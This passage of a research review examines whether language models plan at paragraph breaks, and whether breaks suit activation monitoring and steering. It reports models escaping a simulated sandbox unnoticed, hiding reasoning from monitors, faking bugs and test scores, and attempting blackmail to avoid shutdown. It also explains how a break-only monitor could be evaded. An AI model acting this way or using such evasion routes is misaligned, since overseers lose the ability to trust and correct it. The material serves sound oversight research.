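Bogdan and colleagues also looked for attention heads that repeatedly attend to particular sentences. They averaged each head's attention weights over all pairs of tokens in two sentences, and ignored pairs of sentences fewer than four apart. Some heads concentrated on a few sentences, mostly plans, doubts and checks, and they call these receiver heads. Sentences that received more of this attention tended to have more influence in the resampling test, but the rank correlation was only 0.22.

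Removing heads gave some evidence that receiver heads matter. The intact model solved 64% of a separate set of problems. When the researchers removed the 512 strongest receiver heads, out of 1,920 heads in total, it solved 28%. When they instead removed the same number of other heads from each layer, it solved 37%, though the two sets overlapped in layers where receiver heads were in the majority. With 256 heads removed, the model solved 49% without the receiver heads and 53% without the other heads, too close to distinguish given the margins of error.

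In another test, the researchers blocked all attention to one sentence at a time and measured how much the model's predictions changed in each later sentence. In the binary-digits problem, blocking the sentence that finished the decimal conversion strongly changed the predictions in two much later sentences, one that introduced a check of the conversion and one that confirmed it. Across the traces, the results agreed weakly with those of the resampling test. The average rank correlation was 0.20 overall and 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart.

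All these methods treat a sentence as one unit. Resampling replaces all of its tokens, blocking hides all of them, and the attention scores average over them. A receiver head might therefore get the same score whether it attends to the full stop, the word "Wait" or the whole sentence. *Thought Anchors* shows that a few sentences guide the reasoning, but it doesn't show that boundary tokens do.

### The answer usually becomes readable late

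If a model planned its whole solution at an early break, a probe at that break might be able to read the answer. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, tested this on 12 tasks with Qwen3-32B and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model they had trained on the tasks. From the activations at each token of the reasoning, their probes predicted the final answer, the next eight tokens or the total length of the reasoning.

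In the parity task, the model must determine whether a digit appears an even or odd number of times in a sequence. The table shows the probability that the probe gave the correct answer right after the model counted each of the last three digits. Guessing would give 0.50. The last column shows the highest probability after the count was complete.

| Model | Third-last digit | Second-last digit | Last digit | Highest value afterwards |
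|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, trained on the tasks | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.94 | 0.97 |

The prompt contains the whole sequence, so a model with enough internal computation could have reached the answer much earlier. The probes did not detect the answer until the model had finished writing out the count.

The probes did better than chance within the first few tokens on questions of common sense and general knowledge. But on almost all tasks, these early predictions were less accurate than the model's answers when it skipped the reasoning. Xu and colleagues conclude that the activations contain a vague impression of the answer, not the result of a planned solution.

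The probes for upcoming text also had a short range. In the 7B model, the correct token was among the top five predictions more than half the time for the next two tokens, and accuracy then declined. The decline came later on tasks such as parity, where the reasoning follows a regular pattern. Predictions of the total length were unreliable on most tasks. They worked for parity, but there the reasoning's length depends on the input's length, which is available to the model.

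*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) also used probes to follow the model's guess at the answer. In almost all traces, the model began without a confident guess. In many, its first confident guess was its final answer, while in others it made one or more different confident guesses first. When the model solved the same question several times, these earlier guesses tended to come at similar points.

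A model may plan its next step even if it represents the final answer only shortly before giving it. For example, it can plan to count the digits one by one before it represents the total. Choosing steps carefully matters more when the model can't predict the answer. Testing for such a plan requires a probe that predicts what the next step will do rather than what the final answer will be.

### Knowing that a step went well

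Activations at the end of a step carry information about whether the model's intermediate answer is right. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) split traces at double newlines, then merged paragraphs until they reached one with a phrase such as "wait" or "alternatively". Another language model labelled the intermediate answer in each chunk as right or wrong. The researchers then trained small probes to predict this label from the final-layer activations at the chunk's last token.

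They measured success by the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen right answer a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance. On test problems from the same dataset, the probes scored above 0.7 for every model, and above 0.9 for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition maths. Many of the best probes were linear. The probes transferred less well to other kinds of problem. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, a probe trained on maths scored 0.84 on maths but 0.63 on logic puzzles.

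The models did not make full use of this information. When the researchers stopped the Llama model at the first answer that the probe gave at least a 0.9 probability of being correct, it solved 88.6% of the maths problems, the same share as without early stopping, and wrote 19% fewer tokens. Without early stopping, the model often kept checking answers that the probe already rated as very likely correct.

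A correctness score describes finished work, so it is closer to separator storage than to planning. Suppose a chunk ends with the right answer, 19, and the probe gives it a 0.95 probability of being correct. The model may then finish, recheck the arithmetic or try another method, and we can't predict which from the score alone. The score could influence the choice, for example if low confidence makes "Wait" more likely, but the probe results don't establish that.

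Zhang and colleagues also probed the ends of earlier paragraphs in each chunk, before the model had stated the answer. Accuracy peaked at 79%. It was 14% lower a tenth of the way through the chunk, 10% lower halfway and 5% lower near the end. This is a kind of lookahead, but a probe could again do fairly well just by detecting how hard the problem is. Accuracy is also a poor measure here, because about 77% of the chunks contained right answers, and a probe that always guessed "right" would score the same. They probed only paragraph ends, so we don't know whether ordinary words would have done as well.

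Breaks also carry information about progress through a solution. In *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (2026), probes on activations at step boundaries identified which step of a school maths problem the model was on. Their accuracy stayed above 0.90 when the researchers moved them between differently trained versions of a model, although a typical solution had four steps in one version and six in another. Other tokens carry this information too. *Neural Chain-of-Thought Search* (Ling, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained a linear map on every token of a trace to predict how much of the solution was complete. After smoothing, its predictions followed the actual progress closely.

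### Words where the reasoning can fork

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, looked for turning points at individual tokens, without dividing the text into steps. They had Qwen3-8B write more than a million tokens of reasoning on competition problems, and measured the model's uncertainty at each position by its entropy:

*H_t = −Σ_j p_{t,j} log p_{t,j}*

Here *p_{t,j}* is the probability of vocabulary item *j* at position *t*. Entropy is zero when the model is certain of the next token. About half the tokens had an entropy below 0.01, and the top 20% were above 0.672. With natural logarithms, 0.672 is close to the entropy of a 60:40 choice between two tokens.

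The tokens with the highest average entropy included "wait", "however", "thus", "because" and "suppose". Those with the lowest mostly completed words, code or formulas. Wang and colleagues call the high-entropy tokens "forking tokens", because a different choice there could send the reasoning in another direction. To test this, they varied the temperature, a sampling setting that makes unlikely tokens more probable when raised. Lowering it only at forking tokens hurt performance much more than lowering it only elsewhere. Raising it at forking tokens gave much better results than raising it elsewhere, where the higher temperature could make the model write nonsense.

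Forking tokens also mattered in training. The researchers used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, but updated the model only on the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy. A 32-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 7.7 points higher on one year's competition problems, and 11.0 points higher on the next year's, than one updated on all tokens. An 8-billion-parameter model did about as well either way. Training only on the other 80% of tokens made results much worse.

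### How many forks come directly after a break?

The entropy at a token depends on the activations at the token before it. For example, if "Wait" follows a double newline, the model computes the probability of "Wait" at the double newline. Forks right after a break therefore fit the boundary hypothesis, while forks in the middle of a sentence count against it.

Most forks can't come directly after a double newline, because there are too few of these breaks. In an experiment by Ling and colleagues, the first tokens after breaks made up 2.9% of the output. If the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy count as forks, at most about 15% of forks (2.9 divided by 20) can come directly after a break. This is a rough estimate, because the two percentages come from different models and problems. It also leaves out forks after full stops and other boundary tokens.

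Forks after breaks may matter more than other forks. In *Speculative Thinking*, Yang, Yue and colleagues (2025) took maths solutions written by a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and examined what came before three words associated with reconsidering.

| Word | Preceded by a token containing a double newline | Preceded by a space |
|---|---|---|
| "alternatively" | 95% | 5% |
| "wait" | 81% | 18% |
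| "hmm" | 30% | 69% |

Yang and colleagues take this as a strong sign that the double newline prompts the model to decide whether to reflect. The figures for "alternatively" and "wait" fit that account, but the figure for "hmm" does not. The figures also give only the share of these words that follow a break, not the share of breaks that are followed by one of these words. The model may also decide before the break. If it detects a possible mistake halfway through a paragraph, it might end the paragraph because it is about to reconsider, just as Claude 3.5 Haiku determines in advance where to break a line of fixed width.

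A "wait" doesn't always change the reasoning. *Oops, Wait* (2026) tracked the probability of the answer through each trace and found that many instances of "wait" occur near a sudden jump in that probability. Instances before the jump tend to extend or reconsider the argument, while instances after it usually introduce a check of a solution the model has already reached.

### Does the first word determine the step?

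Ling and colleagues tested the importance of the first word more directly. A larger model wrote only the first token of each step, and a smaller model wrote the rest. Average accuracy rose by 6.2%, although the larger model supplied only 2.9% of the tokens. In another experiment, the researchers replaced the model's own choice of first word in each step with a random pick from eight options, including "So", "Then" and "Wait". This lowered average accuracy over four tests by 3.0 points in a model with 1.5 billion parameters and by 4.3 points in one with 7 billion.

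The word after a break therefore affects the result, although models seem able to recover from many poor choices. Showing that this position is special would require a comparison in which the larger model supplies the same number of tokens at uncertain positions elsewhere, because that could help just as much.

Ling and colleagues also report that "Wait" led to a step of reflection more than 90% of the time, and "Alternatively" to a new approach more than 95% of the time. "Thus" led about equally often to new deductions and summaries. These figures probably overstate how much the first word controls the rest of the step. Another language model classified each step, and the example prompt included the step's first word, so a step that opened with "Wait" would look like reflection whatever followed.

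Even if the first word largely determines the kind of step, the break before it need not contain a plan. Activations at a double newline can make "Wait" likely, but activations at every token help predict the next one. Once "Wait" is in the text, the model can use it to generate the rest of the step. For the break to count as a planning site, its activations would also have to influence the rest of the step in ways that don't depend on the first word.

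There is some evidence for such an influence just before "wait". In *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025) found a small set of features at the positions before "wait" that raise or lower the word's probability. Changing these features led the model to reason differently, for example by restarting from the beginning, recalling earlier knowledge, expressing uncertainty or double-checking. This suggests that the features affect how the model reasons as well as whether it writes "wait". If "wait" follows breaks as often in their model as in Yang and colleagues', many of these positions are breaks, but the result would be equally interesting at an ordinary word.

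The start of a reasoning trace is also a boundary, and the choice made there can affect the whole trace. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) studied models trained on a mixture of straightforward solutions and solutions with backtracking. The first few tokens of a trace largely determined which style the model used. That choice correlated with irrelevant features of the question's wording, not with the structure of the problem, so a model that commits to a style early has not necessarily planned its solution.

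### Step boundaries compared with other positions

Few studies directly compare boundaries with other positions. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) did so with activation patching. Its prompts stated some facts, gave a logical expression and ended with a query. In Qwen3-8B, patching had its main effect at the truth value of a fact in early layers, at the last token of the expression in middle layers, and at the last token of the query in late layers. Patching other tokens, including the logical operators, had a negligible effect. The same pattern held in all four models tested.

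Two of these three positions were bound to matter, because the paired prompts differed at the truth value and the model produces its answer from the end of the query. The more informative result is that the last token of the expression mattered while the operators inside it did not. Like the full stop of a sentence, that token is the first that can attend to the complete unit. This shows a causal advantage for a boundary, but the model was processing a finished expression in a prompt, not choosing its own next step.

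Averaging over a whole step can also bias a probe, because later tokens have access to more of the step than earlier ones (*Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, 2026). A probe at the break may therefore beat one that averages over the step just because the break comes last. A fairer comparison would use single tokens equally far from the next step's first informative word.

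Resampling could provide the target for such a probe. Researchers could have the model continue a trace 100 times from each break and record how often the next step checks, calculates or changes approach. They could then test whether activations at the break predict these proportions better than activations at ordinary words do. To find out whether the model uses that information, they could replace the activations at the break with those from another trace, while keeping the first word of the next step fixed. If the rest of the step changed to match the other trace, the activations at the break would be influencing more than the choice of a first word such as "So" or "Wait".

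## Are breaks good places to monitor or steer long answers?

A monitor that reads a model's activations at each paragraph break could predict roughly what the next paragraph will be about before the model writes any of it. If the monitor predicts dangerous instructions, the provider could stop the answer there.

Monitors currently read mostly text. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), says that one AI model typically reviews another's actions and written reasoning. AISI staff are finding this kind of oversight less dependable. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

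A Chinese news article on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing any working, solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. The limit for the models tested before it was about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

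In another test, models tried to escape from a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can do. A monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 without safeguards escaped unnoticed in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions.

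A model that solves a 40-minute problem without writing anything must do the reasoning in its activations, so reading them becomes more valuable. But these tests measured text and actions, so they don't show that reading activations would work better.

A warning based on the activations at a paragraph break would come only slightly earlier than one based on the text. Those activations carry about as much information about the paragraph as its first five tokens. When Pochinkov and colleagues gave a model more of the real paragraph, its ability to write a similar one stopped improving after about 20 tokens. A provider could therefore get much the same warning by holding back 5 to 20 tokens of text and running an ordinary classifier on them. Reading the activations has a clearer advantage when the text looks harmless, for example when a model is about to present an invented result as real.

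### False alarms at 12 breaks and at 1,500 tokens

Suppose an answer is 1,500 tokens long and has 12 paragraph breaks. A monitor that reads only the breaks covers 12 / 1,500, or 0.8%, of positions. Suppose also that each reading has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, and that one alarm is enough to flag the answer. If the readings are independent, the chance of flagging a harmless answer after *n* readings is:

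*P(flag) = 1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ*

This gives 1.2% for 12 readings and 78% for 1,500.

A monitor that reads every token can get back to 1.2% with a threshold strict enough to make the false alarm rate per reading 125 times lower, at 0.0008%. If scores on harmless text follow a normal distribution, the threshold would rise from 3.1 to 4.3 standard deviations above the mean. A harmful passage would then need a higher score at some token to be flagged, but the monitor would check it at many more tokens.

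Real readings are also far from independent. Neighbouring tokens usually concern the same subject, and attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. If a probe for dangerous chemistry misclassifies a school lesson as a recipe, it will probably do so throughout the lesson. To show how much this matters, the middle column of the table assumes that all readings within a paragraph agree but different paragraphs are independent.

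| Readings per answer | All independent | Agree within each paragraph | Agree throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 breaks | 1.2% | 1.2% | 0.1% |
| All 1,500 tokens | 78% | 1.3% | 0.1% |

If readings agree within each paragraph, the 13 paragraphs behave like 13 readings, and reading every token adds almost no false alarms. Real answers probably fall between the first two columns, so comparing 1.2% with 78% exaggerates the advantage of reading only the breaks.

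Even a 1.2% false positive rate is high if harmful answers are rare. Suppose one answer in 10,000 is harmful and the monitor catches 80% of those. Out of a million answers, it would flag 80 harmful ones and about 12,000 harmless ones, so only about one flag in 150 would be correct. Such a monitor could select answers for a slower check, but if it blocked every answer it flagged, nearly all the blocked answers would be harmless.

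Developers can also pool the readings, which means combining the scores from many tokens into one and comparing that with a single threshold. They can then set the false alarm rate per answer directly, by choosing the threshold on a sample of harmless answers. Averaging also reduces noise, but correlation limits the benefit. If every pair of scores has correlation *ρ*, the average of *n* scores is as reliable as the average of this many independent ones:

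*n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)*

If the correlation between readings is *ρ* = 0.1, reading all 1,500 tokens is equivalent to about 10 independent readings, and reading only the 12 breaks is equivalent to about 6. Reading 125 times as many positions less than doubles the effective number of readings.

A short harmful passage can have little effect on an average over the whole answer. If 30 of the 1,500 tokens score four standard deviations too high, the average rises by only 0.08, while at *ρ* = 0.1 it typically varies by 0.32 between harmless answers. The highest score would still reflect the passage, but every token would again be a chance for a false alarm. An average over a moving window of about 30 tokens is a compromise between the two.

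Monitoring only at breaks saves hardly any computation if the monitor is a linear probe. The model has already computed the activations, and scoring a vector with 8,192 entries takes 8,192 multiplications, compared with roughly 70 billion for Llama-3.1-70B to process the token. Monitoring only at breaks makes more sense for slow methods, such as the continuation decoder that Pochinkov and colleagues used, which generates up to 128 tokens per reading. For a 1,500-token answer with 12 breaks, the decoder could generate 1,536 extra tokens if it ran only at the breaks, compared with 192,000 if it ran at every token.

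### Which positions do researchers read?

In recent studies, Zhang and colleagues probed only the last token of each chunk of reasoning, Ling and colleagues probed every token and smoothed the results, and other researchers averaged the activations over a whole step. No published study seems to have compared a monitor that reads only breaks with one that reads every token, or with one that reads as many ordinary words as there are breaks, when all have the same rate of false alarms per answer.

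Some evidence about positions comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a study of Anthropic's Claude models. It introduces the Jacobian lens, which lists the words that the activations at a token make the model more likely to write, either immediately or later. The researchers measured how a small change to the residual stream *h* at layer *ℓ* and position *t* affects the final layer at that position and every later position *t′*. They averaged these effects over 1,000 texts:

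*J_ℓ = E[ ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t ], with t′ ≥ t*

The lens multiplies a token's activations by *J_ℓ*, normalises the result and applies the model's output matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. The averaging makes the lens pick out words that the model could write in many contexts, not only in the current one.

The lens often showed words that were absent from the text at that point, and some that never appeared in it.

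| Situation | Position of the reading | Words in the reading |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the second line of a couplet | Start of the line | "fight", the coming rhyme |
| Silently counting the characters in each line | Newline after a 40-character line | "forty" |
| Inventing a software bug after failing to find one | A comma, then the verb "add" | "panic", then "fake" |
| Falsifying a file of test scores | Part of a field name | "manipulation" |
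| Secretly correcting a tool's wrong output | Boundary of the tool call | "hiding" |
| Reading a user's report of a painkiller overdose | The word "is" in the user's message | "unsafe", "dangerous" |

Some of these positions are boundaries, but several are ordinary words. In the invented-bug case, "fake" appeared at the verb, before the model had written any word related to deception. It then stayed in the readings throughout the passage where the model switched between inventing a bug and making one more genuine attempt. A monitor that read only paragraph breaks would have missed the earliest signs.

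The couplet began "The soldier marched into the night," and Claude ended the second line with "coming fight". When the researchers swapped the lens directions for "fight" and "light", Claude wrote "morning light" instead. The planned rhyme therefore influenced the word before it. But they made the swap at every token position, so the result doesn't show that Claude stores the rhyme at the line break.

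One experiment compared positions more directly, using a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks and had become more broadly misaligned as a result. On 40 ordinary coding requests, the researchers counted words such as "fake", "trick" and "secretly" among the top ten readings. They counted at the colon after "Assistant", just before the answer, and at the word "I", which they forced the model to start its answer with. They also averaged the counts over the first 20 tokens of answers the model wrote freely.

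The signal was strongest at "I", one token after the boundary, rather than at the boundary. This word may be a special case because it refers to the model itself.

A normally trained model showed almost no such words at "I". But 40 requests are too few to establish a low false alarm rate. Even if none had caused a false alarm, the true rate could be as high as 7% per answer, at 95% confidence (1 − 0.05^(1/40) ≈ 0.07).

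Harmless text can also produce readings that look suspicious. When Claude played a fictional character, "fictional" and "disclaimer" often ranked highly at the token that opens its turn. In a separate test, the researchers treated "fictional" as a sign that the model had recognised an artificial scenario. A monitor that flagged this word could raise an alarm on many turns of the same role play, which is another reason not to treat readings as independent.

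### What a break monitor would miss

With 12 breaks in 1,500 tokens, the average paragraph is about 115 tokens long. If a model starts a harmful passage just after a break, it can finish it before the next reading. Sometimes no reading at the break could have predicted the passage, because it depended on random sampling partway through the paragraph. Bogdan and colleagues found signs of this in reasoning traces.

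The internal signs of a subject can also appear and disappear between two breaks. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Claude read lists of four 20-word blocks, each from a different category. At the start of a block, words from the new category filled the readings of Claude's internal state, including some that the list had not reached yet. The old category disappeared within a few words. If the same happens in ordinary text, a short digression may leave no trace at the next paragraph break.

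A user could defeat the monitor by asking for an answer in a single paragraph. Code, tables and lists also put breaks in different places from prose. A practical system would need a fallback, such as taking a reading after every 50 tokens without a break.

A plan may also be spread over many tokens, which could be why Hanna and Ameisen's swaps at the end of a story prompt rarely changed the animal. A probe at one break may detect only part of such a plan, or none of it.

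In Llama 3.1 70B, the line break in a couplet seems to hold a copy of the rhyme that the model doesn't use. A monitor can still read a copy like this and will often be right on ordinary text, but the copy need not match what the model goes on to do. If developers trained a model to avoid triggering the monitor, the training could remove the unused copy without changing the behaviour. Removing information the model relies on would be harder, because it would also affect the output.

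The Jacobian lens can also miss information, even at newlines. Claude can continue text with a fixed line width and break the lines in the right places, but no numbers appeared in the lens readings while it did so. When the researchers asked how long the lines were, numbers appeared at 20 positions and Claude answered "46". When they replaced the lens directions for numbers in the forties with those for the sixties, the answer changed to "65", but the same replacement didn't change where Claude broke its lines. The lens therefore misses the line width when Claude uses it to break lines, although Gurnee and colleagues traced this information to the newline in an earlier Claude model.

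The researchers warn that the lens might miss a well-practised harmful behaviour in the same way. A plan may also be hard to recognise if no single token names it. They recommend using the lens alongside other tools and don't consider it sufficient for monitoring.

### Steering at the end of each reasoning step

In *SEAL*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested steering at breaks more directly, trying to make reasoning models recheck their work less often. They split reasoning traces at double newlines and sorted the steps by keyword. They classed steps that began with "Wait" or contained phrases such as "think again" as reflection, steps that began with "Alternatively" or mentioned "another method" as transitions, and the rest as execution. On problems of the same difficulty, a 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote more steps of every kind when it got the answer wrong, largely because each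 extra reflection or transition led to several more execution steps.

The researchers then had each model solve 1,000 maths problems and averaged its activations at the double newlines for each kind of step. The steering vector is the difference between two averages:

*S = H̄(execution) − H̄(reflection and transition)*

On new problems, they added *S* to the activations in a single layer, only at double newlines. The table shows accuracy and average length in tokens, before and after steering, for two models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. In the "most probable token" columns, the model always chose the most probable next token.

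| Model and test | Accuracy, most probable token | Length, most probable token | Accuracy, random sampling | Length, random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, maths | 67.0% → 78.0% | 4,526 → 3,154 | 79.9% → 81.6% | 4,021 → 2,976 |
| 7B, maths | 85.8% → 89.4% | 3,389 → 2,661 | 89.7% → 91.3% | 3,334 → 2,695 |
| 1.5B, code | 18.5% → 28.5% | 8,205 → 6,923 | 29.6% → 32.2% | 7,639 → 6,468 |
| 7B, code | 44.5% → 51.7% | 6,856 → 5,974 | 49.7% → 56.3% | 6,609 → 5,871 |

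Steering shortened the reasoning in every case, by 11% to 30%. The headline accuracy gain of 11 points is less impressive than it looks, because switching to random sampling without steering raised the small model's maths accuracy by 13 points. A model that always chooses its most probable token can get stuck in a loop of rechecking, and steering may have helped largely by breaking such loops. In a 32-billion-parameter model, steering cut the length of maths solutions by 19% but raised accuracy by only 0.6 points, and accuracy on the harder problems fell by 1.1 points.

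When Chen and colleagues used a vector that discouraged execution steps instead, the 7B model's maths accuracy fell from 85.8% to 65.0%. The vector taken from maths problems also worked on code, and did better there than one taken from coding problems, perhaps because the maths problems were more varied.

A simpler way to reduce rechecking is to lower the probability of words such as "wait" and "alternatively". Models then expressed more of their doubts using different words, while steering reduced these reworded doubts too. So steering does more than block those words, although it could work by discouraging a wider range of openings, such as "Let me check". With random sampling, the simpler method came close to steering. On maths, the 7B model reached 90.3% with 2,831 tokens using the simpler method, and 91.3% with 2,695 tokens using steering.

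All of this could happen without a plan at the break. Chen and colleagues say the activations at a double newline contain the information of the whole step. If so, *S* distinguishes kinds of finished step, and adding it makes the activations resemble those at the end of an execution step. That could make another execution step more likely.

The researchers varied the layer, the strength and the kind of step, but not the token position. The same vector might have worked just as well at every token or at randomly chosen words.

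### One break, every break or every token?

The attention formula shows roughly how much strength steering loses when it is limited to a single position. Suppose researchers add a vector *δ* at one break, *b*. If the attention weights stay the same, a head in the next layer passes *A_ib W_O W_V δ* on to a later position *i*. A head that gives the break 2% of its attention therefore passes on only 2% of *W_O W_V δ*. If the researchers add *δ* at every token instead, the head passes on all of *W_O W_V δ* because the weights sum to one. Position *i* also receives *δ* directly.

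Steering at one break can still have a large effect if important heads attend strongly to it, as they do when Gemma 2 9B writes couplets. In most of the models tested on couplets, steering at one break had little effect. A larger *δ* could make up for low attention, but it could also push the activations at the break far outside their normal range.

A single change can affect later text in two ways. It may alter the next few words, which then influence everything after them. Attention heads may also read from the changed position much later. In one experiment with the Jacobian lens, researchers told Claude that they might have implanted a thought in its activations, and added the direction for a word such as "lightning" throughout the user's message. Claude named the word in 54% of trials, although the researchers did not change the activations in its answer. The added direction did not make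 Claude write the word before it was due to name the thought. When the researchers disabled the 1% of middle-layer heads that best copy such information between tokens, Claude named the word in only 9% of trials.

This shows that a change to earlier text can have a delayed and specific effect, but the change covered every token of a message rather than one break, and the answer was short. Over many paragraphs, repeating the change at each break is probably more reliable, because later tokens then always have a steered position nearby. SEAL does this, and it alters only about 3% of positions if breaks are as common as in Ling and colleagues' traces.

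Steering at every token is more likely to cause side effects, because it also changes the activations at calculations, names and other words unrelated to the target. When Jung and colleagues steered Gemma 4 31B strongly at every token, its stories broke down.

A model can also lose abilities while still writing fluently. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the researchers removed the ten strongest lens directions at every token, except those for words the model was about to write. Claude Sonnet 4.5 still wrote fluently and did about as well as before on multiple-choice questions. But in the heaviest version, its accuracy on questions that require two steps of reasoning fell almost to zero. Its translations and summaries became worse than those of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Removing these directions is a much larger change than adding one steering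 vector, but the results show that fluent text is a poor test for side effects.

Even a narrower change, meant only to make Claude less suspicious, could make it more dangerous. In a test scenario, Claude had the opportunity to blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. When the researchers removed directions for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "simulation" at every token, the share of runs in which Claude wrote that the scenario was a test fell from 71% to 3%, and attempted blackmail rose from none to 13 of 180 runs.

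Steering only at breaks should interfere less with the text in between than steering at every token, but the SEAL experiments don't test this. A fair test would adjust the steering strength until both methods shortened the reasoning equally, then compare how many errors each caused.

### Training models to compute more at chosen positions

Developers can also use training to change what a model computes at a boundary, without altering its activations during use. The Jacobian lens researchers tried this with Claude Haiku 4.5. They cut off records of the model's work at a random turn, added a question such as whether there were principles it should be considering, and trained the model only on the reflection that followed.

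They then tested the model without asking for any reflection. In one test, it had to summarise work in which an agent had invented a software bug. Its average dishonesty score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Words such as "honestly" and "ethical" had become more common in the readings at the last 30 tokens of the prompt. Removing the directions for such words raised the score to 0.22, so most of the improvement depended on those directions.

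Another approach adds positions where the model can compute before it continues. In 2023, Wang and others placed special "planning tokens" before each reasoning step, and generated them from a base model's hidden states. Unlike a newline, such a token has no other function in the text. Noci, Bachmann and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking into the Future*, describe this as a forerunner of their own method, latent lookahead, which works as follows:

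1. The model reads the question and produces a final-layer vector, from which it would normally choose the first token of its answer.
2. The software feeds that vector back in as the next input instead. It repeats this until there are *τ* such vectors, called latent tokens.
3. During training, the *j*th latent token has to predict the *j*th token of the correct answer, so the model learns to anticipate later parts of the answer.
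4. The latent tokens can attend to each other in both directions, which allows predictions about later tokens to correct earlier ones. The model then chooses its first visible token.

In a Sudoku, for example, the first empty cell might allow either 1 or 3. If a later cell in the same row allows only 3, the first must be 1. A model that must fill in the first cell immediately may guess wrong, while one that has already worked out the later cell can choose correctly.

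Noci and colleagues trained two-layer models from scratch on four kinds of puzzle. For comparison, they trained other models with the same number of dummy tokens after the question. These tokens provide extra computation but don't have to predict the answer.

| Task | Ordinary training | Dummy tokens | Latent lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 Sudoku | 78.0% | 86.0% | 93.5% |
| 9×9 Sudoku | 12.5% | 12.5% | 35.5% |
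| Finding which node a graph connects to | 80.5% | 82.5% | 91.8% |
| Mazes | 18.5% | 19.5% | 21.5% |

Latent lookahead also beat the dummy tokens, so extra computation alone doesn't explain the gains. A lack of layers doesn't explain them either, since an ordinary 32-layer model solved only 80.0% of the small Sudokus. The maze result could be chance, because three percentage points is only six of the about 200 test mazes.

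The benefits have not yet carried over to general language models. When Noci and colleagues added latent lookahead to pretrained models with 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, results on maths and logic were mixed, and overall about the same as with ordinary training. The models seemed to have difficulty learning to look ahead.

In the main experiments, the extra computation came at a boundary, directly after the question. In tests on small Sudokus with three or more rounds of lookahead, placing the rounds one after another from the start of the answer worked better than scattering them at random. This favours computing early, but the experiment did not compare line or paragraph breaks with other positions.

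Noci and colleagues suggest that future models could choose where to look ahead based on their own uncertainty. In a reasoning trace, most of the uncertain tokens are in the middle of paragraphs, so most of the extra computation would happen there.
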